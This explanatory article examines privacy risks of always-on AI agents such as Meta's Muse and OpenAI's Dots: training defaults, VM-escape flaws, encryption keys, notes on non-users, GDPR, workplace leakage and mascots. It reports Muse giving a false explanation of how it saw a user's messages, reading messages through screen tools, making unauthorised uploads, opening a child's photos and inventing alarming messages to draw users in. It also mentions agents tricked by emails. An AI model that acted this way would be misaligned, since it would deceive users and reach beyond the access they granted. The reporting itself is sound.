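Meta can also use conversations with Muse to train its models unless the user objects. The setting is on by default, according to GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls for access* (2026), which covers the agent's European launch on December 7. Turning it off also excludes earlier conversations from future development, but presumably can't undo their effect on models already trained, so users are better protected if they object early.

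Meta says it leaves out interactions that contain private messages, such as emails or Instagram direct messages. That covers a chat in which Muse quotes an email from the job seeker's former manager, but it may not cover a later chat in which the job seeker and Muse discuss her interviews without quoting anything. TIME does not report whether turning off training also stops the shared lessons.

Meta says its advertising systems do not get Muse conversations or data from the virtual machines. To earn money, it plans to take a small fee from transactions. *Meta's new motto* (Fried, 2026) points out that some of Muse's privacy protections do not apply to people who use Meta AI, the company's chatbot, through Facebook or Instagram. Someone who discusses an illness with both products may therefore get different protection for each conversation.

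Courts can order a company to hand over user data that it can read. In 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times*. For several months, OpenAI kept many users' chats even after they pressed "delete". An agent's notes could be more useful to a lawyer than the original emails, because the agent has already worked out who is in a dispute with whom. US courts can also order people to hand over documents they control, and Muse's users can export their notes, so the other side in a divorce might not need to approach Meta for them.

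Thieves have a strong reason to attack a system that holds many people's accounts. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) reports that in the weeks before launch, Meta's engineers hurried to fix flaws that could have let someone break out of a Muse virtual machine. At least one flaw might have let an ordinary Muse user reach sensitive databases inside Meta. An anonymous source at Meta complained of "half-baked protections" and said many senior engineers thought a massive data breach was inevitable.

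That prediction comes from one person, but in an internal post, three Meta executives also mentioned "a sudden spike" in reports of such escapes and described weeks of work to limit what the agents could reach. A spokesperson told Koebler that Meta was proud of its work to make Muse safe, secure and private. Security teams are supposed to find serious flaws before a launch, but the timing is worrying because the push began on August 27 and Meta released Muse on September 8, before the work was finished.

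### What OpenAI promises

OpenAI makes similar promises. *Security & privacy* says individual users can decide whether OpenAI trains on their data, and can delete their memories, conversations and account data when they choose. OpenAI's account of how it protects dots says each dot works only across the apps its owner connects.

The general promises predate Dots, and they fit a chatbot better than an agent with its own computer. Suppose a dot reads a contract overnight, saves a summary in a file and makes a note of the renewal date. If its owner later deletes the conversation in which the dot mentioned the contract, a promise about conversations doesn't settle what happens to the file. A promise about memories probably covers the note, provided the owner knows it exists.

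Both products run the agent on the provider's computers. A user comparing them should therefore ask whether the company's own staff could open the files, which matters just as much as the training switch.

### How a key held by the user would work

Mark Zuckerberg wrote in August that people should have a fully private mode for personal agents, in which even Meta "cannot see or grant access to your information." Meta's planned version, Confidential VM, would run each virtual machine in a trusted execution environment, and users would keep the keys on their own devices.

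Ordinary encryption protects data while it is stored or sent, but a computer normally has to decrypt data before working on it, and whoever controls the computer can then read it. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer designed to prevent this. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that it encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only for computation, so the data should stay private even if someone has taken over the operating system. Meta's *Private Processing Technical Whitepaper*, about a similar system for WhatsApp, includes Meta among the parties that must not be able to view the data.

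Meta's final design for Muse may differ, but systems of this kind usually work as follows:

1. The provider's server starts the virtual machine inside the protected area.
2. The processor computes a short digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded, signs it and sends it to the user's phone. Engineers call this attestation.
3. The phone compares the fingerprint with that of a version it trusts, ideally one that outside experts have inspected. If the software has changed, the fingerprint will differ and the phone will refuse to continue.
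4. If they match, the phone sends the key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area.
5. The agent unlocks its files and works on them there. It encrypts anything it saves to the provider's disks.

The key stops some people from reading the data and makes no difference to others.

| Who wants the data | Standard Muse | With a key only the user holds |
|---|---|---|
| A curious Meta employee | Could look, but policy forbids it | Sees only encrypted data |
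| A thief who takes over the server underneath | Might read the user's files | Should find only encrypted data |
| A court that sends an order to Meta | Meta could hand over readable files | Meta has nothing readable, but the court can still order the user to export them |
| An attacker who fools the agent with an email | Gets what the agent can open and send | The same |

Encryption doesn't protect the files from an agent that has been tricked, because the agent has to read them to do its job. Encryption also leaves the original emails with the company that provides the mailbox.

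An agent that works at night makes the key harder to manage. If the user's phone is off, the protected area has to hold the key until morning. If the server restarts at 3:00 a.m., the agent may have to stop until the phone can send the key again. If the user loses the only copy of the key, nobody can recover the notes.

Meta already offers a sealed mode called Incognito Chat for conversations with Meta AI. *Meta AI’s Incognito Chat* reports that the mode runs in a trusted execution environment and keeps nothing between conversations. It praises the design but notes that it makes personalized advertising and human safety reviews harder. An always-on agent can't forget everything this way because it needs its notes. The model also has to read those notes, so Meta would have to protect the computers that run the model as well as the user's virtual machine.

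Such systems can have flaws. The security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's version before it launched and found several that would have undermined its privacy. Meta has since patched them all. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) concludes that trusted execution environments "aren't a silver bullet". For example, if the fingerprint leaves out one file that the software loads, an insider could change that file without changing the fingerprint the phone checks.

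Muse launched without Confidential VM, which Meta planned to add later in 2026. TIME wrote on October 6 that it was not yet available. GeekRadar's report on the European launch two months later mentions only the standard virtual machine. Unless the app indicates otherwise, users should assume that Meta is still technically able to read their files.

### What did Muse read on Jason Aten's Mac?

In September, Jason Aten, a columnist for the business magazine Inc., was messaging his podcast co-host, Stephen Robles, about the new iPhones. Moments later, Muse sent Aten a notification suggesting that the conversation would make a good column and offering to do the research. It also mentioned a message from his editor about having a column ready for Monday.

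In TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission*, Aten says that he never let Muse read his messages and remembers "explicitly choosing not to". When he questioned the agent, it gave a false explanation.

Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, denied that Muse could have read a user's private messages without permission. He said the Mac app can read messages only if the user turns on both the Messages connector in Muse and Full Disk Access, a Mac permission that lets an app open files belonging to other apps (Сизов, 2026, *Журналіст припустив, що Muse читає особисті повідомлення користувача без дозволу*).

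Manton Reece, a Mac developer, tested part of Meta's account. He added code to his own app to read the file where Apple's Messages app stores conversations, and macOS blocked it because his app lacked Full Disk Access. He then tried to reach the file by controlling another app, and macOS displayed a permission request, which Aten would presumably have noticed. In *Muse privacy and trust*, Reece (2026) is fairly confident that Muse does not read the file without permission, though he agrees that the agent made up its first explanation.

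Those tests make it unlikely that Muse secretly opened the file, but an app can also read messages off the screen. In November, Reuters worked with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute to find out how Muse had accessed Signal messages. According to Constantin, Muse read them on a Mac through Apple's accessibility and screenshot tools, and on an Android phone through notifications. The same requests failed on an iPhone.

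macOS normally asks before it lets an app use those tools. Aten might have allowed one of them for another purpose, such as letting Muse operate his browser, without realizing that it could expose his messages. That would fit his memory of refusing access to them, and it would mean that Stone's two settings are not the only way in. But nobody has shown that this is what happened on his computer.

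Muse's own statements do little to settle such disputes. Meta employees received bank balances and other strange messages from Muse, and Reuters could not determine whether these were other people's data or inventions. A member of Meta's AI team told colleagues that built-in prompts push Muse to engage users between sessions, and that it seemed to make up messages in response. He said these tended to be about uncomfortable topics such as money and security. If he is right, some apparent privacy breaches are a fault in how the agent starts conversations, but a user who receives an unfamiliar bank balance cannot tell whether it is invented or belongs to someone else.

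*Meta Muse AI Agent Raises Privacy Concerns at Launch* (Chen, 2026) reports that Meta's own testing before the launch uncovered unauthorized uploads of data and found Muse accessing a child's private photos in iCloud, Apple's online storage service. Meta's public account is more general. Sheasha writes that the company made Muse more secure in response to extensive use by its own staff.

By Meta's account, testing caught the problem with the photos before any customer had the product. The photos also illustrate a risk that a bug fix may not remove. Families often share devices and storage, so a parent who gives an agent access to "my photos" may also give it access to a child's.

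### Can such knowledge steer people?

If Muse notes that someone responds to nudges after 10 p.m., it might use this to help them, by reminding them to take their medicine, or to benefit somebody else, by suggesting a hotel when they are tired and unlikely to compare prices. *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*, by the US privacy group EPIC, warns that the word "agent" may mislead people into thinking the software has a duty to act in their interest.

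Meta's fees give it a reason to care what people buy. Suppose 10 million people each spend $1,000 a year through an agent, and its suggestions move 1% of that spending to companies that pay the provider. Those companies gain $100 million in sales, but this is an average of only $10 per user, which few would notice.

TIME's examination does not show how much such nudges change what people do. Unlike a chatbot that waits for a topic to arise, an always-on agent has the advantage of choosing both the topic and the moment. The effect probably also depends on what the agent is trying to influence.

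Purchases and habits may be easier to influence than political views. Many people have held their political opinions for years, and friends and news reports keep reinforcing them. Few people have such firm views about which of two similar hotels to book. An agent can also affect a purchase without changing anyone's mind. If it shows the user only two of 50 hotels, the user will probably pick one of them and genuinely approve of the choice.

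The agent can also learn faster from purchases than from changes of opinion. It finds out within minutes whether a suggestion led to a booking, and it can try a different wording or hour next time. It would need a survey to learn whether someone's view of a tax had shifted. Habitual purchases also let it test suggestions often. A person who orders dinner three times a week gives it about 150 chances a year to learn what works.

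Effects on spending may be weaker, because users can check a price more easily than a political argument, and someone who overpays for a hotel may stop trusting the agent's suggestions. Muse also asks before buying, although an approval request for one hotel does not show the 48 that the agent left out.

Researchers could measure this by giving two groups the same agent and letting it keep notes on nudges for only one group. If the group with notes spent more with companies that pay the provider, and got no better prices or hotels, the notes would be benefiting the provider at the users' expense. If that group paid more bills on time and spent the same amount as the other group, the notes would be serving their stated purpose, according to Meta.

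## What happens to people and employers who did not choose the agent?

A Muse user can open the agent's notes, correct them and object to Meta training models on their chats. Other people who appear in the notes, such as the user's sister, can't open them and probably don't know they exist.

### A page for each person

Karan Joshi, an AI safety researcher, obtained Muse's internal instructions and shared them with WIRED. The instructions call for a "page for every person in the user's life" (Wilkins, 2026, *Meta's Muse Is Spying on All Your Friends and Family*). Joshi thinks Meta wants to understand its users' relationships with real people, and finds this "honestly pretty creepy".

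The hourly updates cover anyone who comes up in the user's chats, messages or emails, whether or not they use Muse. According to TIME's review of the instructions, Muse records how these people met the user, what interests they share, what they have argued about, and the "tensions and alliances" in their social group.

Actual pages probably vary a lot. A dentist's page may hold little more than a phone number, while a sister's could hold years of family quarrels, mostly as her brother described them, and she has no chance to give her side.

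Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, warns that there is no way to opt out, and that 3.9 billion users of Meta's services could feed the agent's memory. That number is an upper limit; in early October, Muse had about 4 million users, or roughly 1.5% of American adults. If they were spread evenly, someone who regularly writes to 50 adults would have a 53% chance of writing to at least one Muse user, and someone who writes to 200 would have a 95% chance. But users cluster, so many people probably appear in no agent's memory while others appear in a dozen. Some users also don't connect their messages to Muse.

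### Whose consent counts?

Meta describes these notes as information about others that users choose to share. Sharing information about a friend may still be unfair to that friend.

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that information should flow by the norms of the setting where someone shared it. A flow has five features: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared. Changing just one of them can break a norm. For example, patients tell doctors about their illnesses, but a doctor who told a patient's employer would violate the patient's privacy.

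Suppose a friend texts a Muse user that she is separating from her husband, and asks the user to keep it private. When Muse reads the text, it also reaches software on Meta's computers, where information she shared in confidence is stored and used to advise somebody. The sender, the subject and the kind of information stay the same. The user can agree to this use of his own secrets but not his friend's. Her husband, whom the text is also about, hasn't agreed to any of this.

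The theory doesn't rule out every note. If a guest tells a host about a nut allergy, an agent that checks the allergy before ordering dinner uses the information for the reason the guest gave it. Norms also change. Most people now accept that email companies scan messages for spam, and they may come to accept agents too. Nissenbaum allows for new flows of information that serve a setting's purposes better than the old ones. Friendship presumably depends on being able to confide in someone, so an agent that made people more guarded would fail that test and leave its user worse off too.

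Better settings could help. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), users can limit a permission to a particular task, service, transaction or period of time. That list does not include a limit by sender, which the user would need to protect the friend.

### Isn't this just an address book?

People have always written down friends' birthdays and children's names without asking, and what they write in diaries can be much crueler than anything Muse is likely to record. If that is acceptable, it isn't obvious why an agent's notes should be less acceptable.

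The main effect of an agent's note-keeping is that less gets forgotten. A careless remark that a friend would have forgotten within months may still be on a page years later. The amount of material also makes some difference, but a smaller one. An agent that updates 100 pages an hour makes up to 2,400 updates a day, more than anyone could make in a diary, but a larger record doesn't hurt anyone by itself.

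What an agent infers about people matters more than the contact details it stores, because an address book contains only what somebody decided to write in it. If a friend of the user cancels two dinners, asks for the name of a good lawyer and starts looking for a one-bedroom apartment, the agent could infer that she is getting divorced and record it before she has told anyone. A perceptive friend might guess the same thing, but would probably keep it to themselves and wouldn't write it down.

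The clearest difference between these files and a diary in a drawer is that a company stores them. Meta's staff are technically able to read them, and a court could order Meta to hand them over. Most people's contacts and photos are already on some company's servers, but keeping a written account of people's relationships there is new. The encrypted version that Meta plans would remove much of this objection, but the agent would still draw conclusions about people who never agreed to it.

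### What European law requires

Muse and Dots reached Europe in December. The EU's main data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), does not apply to individuals engaged in "a purely personal or household activity". Without this household exemption, anyone who kept a list of friends' birthdays would have legal duties to those friends.

The EU's highest court interprets the exemption narrowly. In 2003, it ruled against Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer who had posted details about her colleagues, including one's foot injury, on a public web page. In 2014, it held that a security camera on a family home was not purely personal because it also filmed the public street. In 2018, it considered notes that Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland took about the people they visited door to door, including their beliefs and family circumstances. The exemption did not cover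 those notes because preaching to strangers goes beyond a person's private life.

Someone whose agent keeps notes on friends to plan dinners is probably still exempt, but a freelancer whose agent keeps notes on clients is not, because that is professional activity. The same agent may well do both from one mailbox.

The provider can't rely on the household exemption, which covers only individuals. Under the GDPR's introductory text, the law still applies to companies that "provide the means" for household processing. It is harder to say how much responsibility the provider has. The law puts most duties on the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and fewer on a processor, which follows a controller's instructions. Meta could argue that users are the controllers because they decide what to connect. But Meta wrote the instruction to keep a page on each person and uses lessons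 from its agents to improve the product, which makes it look a lot like a controller.

In the Finnish case, the court held the religious community jointly responsible for its members' notes even though it had no access to them. By that reasoning, Meta might remain responsible for Muse's files even if it encrypted them. In 2021, Ireland's data protection regulator fined WhatsApp, which Meta owns, €225 million, partly for failing to tell people who didn't use WhatsApp what it did with their phone numbers, which it had taken from users' address books. WhatsApp has challenged the decision in court.

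As a controller, Meta would need a legal ground for keeping a page on someone who hasn't consented. It could claim a legitimate interest, which it would have to weigh against that person's interests. Sensitive information, such as someone's health, religion or sexual orientation, needs a stronger ground, such as explicit consent, so keeping a text about a friend's depression would be difficult to justify.

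A controller must also normally tell people that it holds their data, usually within a month. Meta might invoke an exception for cases where this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. That argument would have some merit, because telling the sister that her brother's agent has a page about her would reveal something about him. People can also ask for a copy of their data or have it deleted, but a full copy of the sister's page might expose what her brother wrote in confidence. If only he held the encryption key to the files, Meta's staff couldn't read her page, but Meta also couldn't find it, which would make her legal rights harder to use.

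The United States has no general federal privacy law. California residents can ask a company to delete their personal information, but only information the company collected from the person asking. This right may not cover a page built from somebody else's messages.

### Agents at work

When OpenAI released its on-request agent in 2025, Privacy International asked what would happen to the data of users, their families and their employers. Like the sister, an employer may have its data handled by an agent it did not choose.

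An account manager at a design firm might have a mailbox full of client contracts. The firm could give her a dot through ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organizations, or she could connect the mailbox to her own Muse without telling anyone. Both agents could read the contracts, but the firm has far more control over the dot.

| | Dot in the company's workspace | Agent the employee connects alone |
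|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits | Administrators, then the employee | The employee |
| Employer's contract with the provider | Covers the workspace | None for this agent |
| Records the employer can inspect | Usage reports and conversation logs | None from the provider |
| When she leaves the firm | The firm can close her account | She keeps the agent and its notes |

OpenAI now enables dots by default on ChatGPT Enterprise, so some employers may get the agent without choosing it. If a firm's administrator missed the change, employees may be creating dots that nobody there has assessed. Each employee would still have to connect their apps, and the firm can restrict which apps they use.

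### What administrators can see and restrict

Before the default changed, administrators could make dots available only to some roles, according to OpenAI's help page. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) also describe controls that apply to ChatGPT Enterprise in general. For each role, an administrator can make a plugin available, install it or disable it. Companies with the newer content controls can also exclude Outlook emails that carry certain sensitivity labels. That could keep the legal department's confidential mail away from the software, if someone labels it correctly.

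Administrators can also export a usage report broken down by user. OpenAI's *New tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* describes a link to compliance software that gives them time-stamped conversations, uploaded files and memories. Employees can now lock a chat behind a PIN to keep colleagues out, but the employer can still see it in the compliance logs. The compliance link is older than Dots, and it is unclear from its list of records whether an employer can read everything a dot writes on its own computer.

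Specialist dots should be easier to restrict because each has its own credentials and a single job. A firm can give its invoice dot access to the accounting system and nothing else. OpenAI is also bringing specialist dots to Agent 365, Microsoft's product for keeping track of agents from different companies. Microsoft (2026) reports that organizations have registered more than 50 million agents there since May, and that this raises the question of who owns each one. Microsoft has a commercial interest in raising that question, but the problem is real, because an agent may keep running with nobody checking its work after the person who set it up changes jobs.

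### How facts move between teams

Companies give teams different permissions for good reasons. Human resources can see medical leave, for example, but designers can't. An agent can get around these limits without breaking any rule.

In ChatGPT Enterprise, an administrator can connect an account once for a whole team. Digital Matters' *ChatGPT Enterprise Admin Checklist* (2026) points out that the connection works with that account's permissions, "not the user's". Suppose the administrator connects a human resources manager's account so that the team can schedule meetings. A designer asks ChatGPT in a Slack channel when a colleague will be back. ChatGPT finds "medical leave until March 3" in a calendar that the designer can't open, and posts the answer where everyone in the channel can read it.

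A program can have more authority than the person asking and use it on that person's behalf. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, after a 1988 article by Norm Hardy. The remedy is to connect a team's agent to an account that has access only to what every member may see. Setting this up takes some care, and an administrator in a hurry may use whichever account already works.

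A personal dot mostly avoids this problem because it works through its owner's accounts, but it can still reveal facts it remembers to people who aren't allowed to see them. Suppose a manager's dot reads a confidential plan to close the Leeds office and makes a note of it. Three weeks later, an employee in Leeds asks the manager whether to order new desks, and the dot drafts a reply suggesting that they wait until June. The manager was allowed to read the plan and answer the email, and file permissions don't control what a reader later writes.

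People also let things slip this way, and the manager might spot the hint before approving the draft. Because of this risk, banks separate staff who advise on mergers from those who trade shares. An agent that serves several people needs similar barriers. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) presented shared agents for teams, and The Decoder's *OpenAI launches workspace agents* reports that they have a persistent memory and draw on several systems. An agent that learns something from the finance director might repeat it to an intern.

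An agent's notes can also keep information that its user is no longer allowed to see. If an employee moves from human resources to marketing, the company will presumably remove her access to the salary files, but the salaries may still be in the notes unless it also clears the agent's memory. Data labels like those Microsoft proposes against prompt injection would solve much of this, but a summary of ten files would need the strictest label of the ten, so many summaries would be off limits to most of the team.

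### How monitoring may affect staff

In the earlier example, an employee's agent worked out that she was looking for a new job. If that agent were a work dot, its guess could end up in a system that her employer can search. This could happen even if the agent wasn't built for surveillance, because it needs to know what people are working on and what they have left undone.

Searching is also getting easier. OpenAI's *Introducing the Admin plugin for ChatGPT Work and Codex* describes a tool that lets administrators ask about workspace activity and change permissions in one conversation. This helps an administrator who manages 5,000 accounts, but it also makes it easier to look up one person.

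Research on older kinds of monitoring gives employers little reason to monitor workers with agents. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (Ravid, White, Tomczak and colleagues, 2023) combined 94 samples with more than 23,000 participants. It found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, and some evidence that it increases stress. Workers had better attitudes when employers were open about monitoring and less invasive. These studies mostly concern systems meant to measure performance. Logs that a company opens only during a legal dispute may bother people less, if they believe the logs have no other use.

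European law limits what employers can read. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a man whose employer had read messages he sent from a work account, including some to his brother and fiancée. The Romanian courts had failed to check whether the employer had warned him in advance how far the monitoring would go. A company that introduces dots would be wise to tell staff which of the agent's records it can open and when it will open them.

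### When employees bring their own agents

An employee who connects a work mailbox to a personal agent, usually to work faster, gives it access to other people's information, which the firm may have promised clients in writing not to share. The household exemption won't help her, because she is using the agent for work. The firm may also find it harder to protect its trade secrets, since the law generally requires it to take reasonable steps to keep them secret.

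Public evidence on how often this happens comes mostly from companies that sell protection against it. In January 2026, the security firm Token Security reported that 22% of its customers had employees using OpenClaw, then called Clawdbot. A company with thousands of employees counts toward that figure even if only one of them uses it, and a security firm's customers aren't a random sample. Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents, surveyed more than 900 executives and technical staff for a report published in 2026. Only about 14% said that all their organization's agents had full security approval before going into use. That figure covers agents built by companies' own teams as well as ones that employees bring in, so it doesn't measure how many people have connected a personal agent to their work email.

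Some employers quickly restricted OpenClaw at work. WIRED reported in February 2026 that Jason Grad, who runs a technology startup, had told his 20 employees to keep it off company hardware and away from work accounts. A Meta executive told his team to keep it off their normal work laptops or risk losing their jobs.

Even a few exceptions can undermine a ban. If 2% of employees connect their own agents, an email to 20 colleagues has a 33% chance of reaching at least one agent, assuming those employees are spread evenly through the firm. The sender can't tell which copy an agent will read.

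Companies can block unapproved apps from connecting to their mail and file systems. This stops the ordinary connectors, but Muse has also read messages from a Mac's screen and from notifications on an Android phone. An employee who gets work messages on a personal phone could expose them to the agent without connecting any work account. A company can require staff to use phones it manages, which costs money and annoys people, or it can offer an approved agent that is good enough that they don't need a private one. Employees will probably find the approved agent more appealing if they know what their boss can read in it.

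## Do a product's name and character change how much access people grant?

Most users decide whether to connect a mailbox before the agent has done any work in it, so they have to judge by the provider's reputation, its promises and the way it presents the product. Meta and OpenAI both use cuddly characters, and critics fear that people will give a character access they would refuse to plain software. Researchers have tested parts of this idea on cars, chatbots and robots, with mixed results.

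### A plush toy, an engineer and an alter ego

OpenAI illustrates Dots with fuzzy, brightly colored creatures. Karo (2026), in *OpenAI Dots Might Be the Biggest Deal for AI Beginners*, describes a blue cloud in a beret, a green frog-like animal, a yellow triangle in round glasses and a pink heart in sunglasses. Users can customize and name the character. Voorhees named his Puck, after the sprite in *A Midsummer Night's Dream*. Anyone who doesn't want a creature can choose a colored letter O, although Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's Dots Dichotomy*, finds even that cute.

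OpenAI's descriptions of dots suggest several different relationships with the user. A heading in its launch post calls dots "an extension of you", and the Japanese version uses a word closer to "alter ego". In CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*, Altman describes a helper, inspired by those in films, that "always has your back", and says people can delegate to a dot as they would to an engineer or a chief of staff. OpenAI's help page uses the plainer term "proactive assistant".

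Each comparison implies a different amount of access. A chief of staff normally reads the boss's mail and often speaks for the boss, while an engineer has no reason to do either. People would hardly need to give permission to an extension of themselves.

Meta gave Muse a mascot called Jolly, a fuzzy creature with rosy cheeks, shortly after the launch. It also plans to sell the Muse Charm, a keychain gadget that resembles a Tamagotchi, the virtual pet of the 1990s. The internal instructions that TIME examined include the lines "You are not a chatbot" and "You are becoming someone." They tell Muse to strengthen its relationship with the user by adapting how it talks and picking up on inside jokes. In voice mode, it must never refer to itself as "AI" and should avoid mentioning that it lacks emotions or isn't human.

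Someone who has installed an AI app and given it access to a mailbox presumably knows that it is AI, so the voice instruction probably deceives few users about that, though it does remove a reminder. The lines TIME quotes don't show how Muse would answer if a user asked directly whether it was human.

A provider could use a plainer label, replacing "Puck would like to read your email" with "Allow mail automation to read every message in this account?" People might well refuse the second request more often, but partly because of the words "every message". A fair test of the name would use the same description of the access in both requests.

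Apple has taken a plainer approach with its assistant, Siri. Apple's chief executive, John Ternus, said in September that the new version was "not designed to be your friend", according to *Cute AI mascots* (2026). The new Siri looks grayer and discourages long conversations.

### How the companies explain the characters

According to *A Clippy marketing moment with Muse* (Sataua, 2026), OpenAI says it wanted characters that seemed approachable without getting in the way of work. It also says that names and distinct looks help people tell agents apart in a shared workspace, and that the animation shows when an agent is busy. Users can skip both the character and the name. OpenAI's explanation doesn't cover why the product is called "dots". Meta did not answer Sataua's questions about Jolly's design.

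People need to tell agents apart in a Slack channel where five colleagues' dots post updates, but a label such as "Priya's invoice agent" would help them do that at least as well as "Puck", because it includes the agent's owner and job.

Critics offer other explanations. Ed Zitron, a publicist who often criticizes the AI industry, told Sataua that the mascots are "entirely marketing". Dellinger (2026), in *Don't Believe His Lies*, warns that Meta may "chibi-wash its image" and distract people from its record with personal data. Chibi is a Japanese style of drawing small, cute figures. Meta restricts Muse to adults, but campaigners quoted in TechRadar's *Is Mark Zuckerberg's cute new AI assistant a surveillance trap?* worry that its toy-like design will attract children and teenagers.

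None of these critics has data on whether Jolly or the dots changed what people connected to their agents. Justin Joseph, who teaches public relations at Boston University, was more cautious, telling Sataua that consumers "may infer" from a cute character that the agent is safe and trustworthy.

In a Vogue Business survey from around the time of Muse's launch, cited by Sataua, 72% of respondents said they would not share card details, and only 31% would let an agent shop for them even if it understood their tastes. The survey did not compare different ways of presenting an agent, so it can't show whether a mascot would have changed those answers.

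### Liking an agent and letting it in

Studies on this subject measure at least four outcomes, and people often treat evidence about one as evidence about the others. Liking is whether users enjoy the agent. Stated trust is how reliable or well-meaning users tell researchers it is. Reliance is whether users act on its work, for instance by sending its draft without reading it. Permissions granted are the accounts users let it open and the actions they let it take.

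The access people grant an agent may not reflect how they feel about it or its maker. A user might love Puck and still give it access only to a calendar. Another might distrust Meta but connect a mailbox anyway, because Muse is of little use without one.

In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos, Amirabdollahian and Dautenhahn, 2015), 40 people met a home robot that either behaved properly or made obvious mistakes. People rated the faulty robot as less trustworthy but were about as likely to follow its strange requests, such as pouring orange juice into a plant. The sample was small, and some participants may have complied because they were in an experiment. Even so, asking people about trust is a poor substitute for observing what they do.

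The best-known evidence about cuteness concerns the first two outcomes. A 2024 study in the *Journal of Research in Interactive Marketing*, summarized in *Cute AI mascots*, found that a baby-like or whimsical appearance made users more attached to AI agents and made the agents seem more trustworthy, and it encouraged marketers to use cuteness. These findings give reason to suspect that Jolly could affect the permissions people grant, but people can find a character trustworthy and still not share their bank details with it.

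Cuteness may also affect how users respond to mistakes. In *Does a Cute Artificial Intelligence Assistant Soften the Blow?* (2021), Lv and colleagues found that customers were more tolerant of a failure by a cute assistant, depending partly on how serious the failure was. For an always-on agent, that tolerance could matter more than the first impression, because a user who forgives a wrongly declined meeting may leave the agent's calendar access unchanged.

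### What did the name "Autopilot" do?

The clearest evidence that a name alone can change beliefs comes from cars. For *What's in a Name?* (2020), Eric Teoh of the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety surveyed about 2,000 drivers on five systems that could steer and control speed but needed the driver to supervise them. Each person heard the names of two systems, without the brand or any description, and answered questions about what would be safe while using them.

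Of the people asked, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", Tesla's system. No more than 33% thought so for any of the other names: Super Cruise, Traffic Jam Assist, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPILOT Assist. Six percent thought they could safely nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3% for the other systems.

A gap of at least 15 percentage points is large for a single name. Some of it may come from Tesla's fame, since many drivers would have recognized "Autopilot" and remembered news reports or videos of people driving hands-free. The survey also measured beliefs about safety, not behavior, and a driver who gives a careless answer may be more careful at 70 miles an hour.

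Experience with a product can outweigh its name. In 2022, the same institute published a survey of about 600 regular users of such systems. In it, 53% of Super Cruise users said they were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users. Super Cruise, unlike Autopilot, let drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved roads, so its users had months of hands-free driving to judge it by as well as its name.

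In 2022, California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". A judge agreed, and the department adopted that finding in December 2025. It threatened to suspend Tesla's license to sell cars in the state for 30 days unless the company changed its marketing. Tesla stopped advertising "Autopilot" there, and in February 2026 the department said it would not suspend the license. Tesla has sued to overturn the finding.

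The case was about whether the words would mislead buyers, so the department did not have to measure how much they changed anyone's driving. It also concerned names that describe a function. "Autopilot" suggests that the car can drive itself, which a regulator can check, while "Puck" makes no such claim. The nearest equivalents in OpenAI's marketing are "chief of staff" and, from its launch post, "built to handle everything".

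### Labels and metaphors for software

In *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"*, Langer, Hunsicker, Feldkamp and colleagues (2022) tested whether people judge the same technology differently when it is called, for example, an "algorithm" or "AI". In a first study with 397 people, the term changed what people assumed about a system, such as how complex it was. In a second study with 622 people, the term also changed how they evaluated systems that make decisions, including how much they trusted them. As in Teoh's survey, participants gave opinions and did not have to hand anything over.

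In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), Inie, Druga, Zukerman and Bender gave 954 people descriptions of fictitious products. Some descriptions used human terms, such as "understands" or "decides", while others described the same functions mechanically. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the products described in human terms. The type of product mattered more, so renaming a dot "probabilistic mail automation" might not make users much more cautious.

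A metaphor can even backfire. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2020), 260 people worked on a task with what they believed was an AI. Each participant saw a metaphor for it. Some metaphors suggested high competence, such as an experienced professional, and others low competence, such as a toddler. People secretly wrote the AI's replies without knowing which metaphor each participant had seen.

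Participants rated the agent higher and were more willing to use it again when the metaphor had suggested low competence, probably because the same performance pleasantly surprised people who expected a toddler's ability but disappointed those who expected an expert's. In another part of the research, however, people choosing which agent to try preferred metaphors that suggested competence and warmth. An impressive label can therefore attract users but leave them disappointed with the product.

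For an agent with deep access, disappointment doesn't undo the effect of the label, because users may stop using the agent without disconnecting it. Suppose a provider offers the same agent to two groups of 1,000 people. It calls the agent a "chief of staff" for one group and a "trainee" for the other:

| Invented figures | "Chief of staff" | "Trainee" |
|---|---|---|
| Connect a mailbox | 600 | 500 |
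| Stop using the agent within a month | 240 (40%) | 100 (20%) |
| Still use it | 360 | 400 |
| Stopped, but left the mailbox connected (three in four) | 180 | 75 |

With the grander label, the provider has fewer active users but more than twice as many mailboxes that an unused agent can still access. An always-on agent, unlike an on-request one, could keep reading them unless the provider pauses it after a period without contact from the user.

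### Voices, "I" and human warmth

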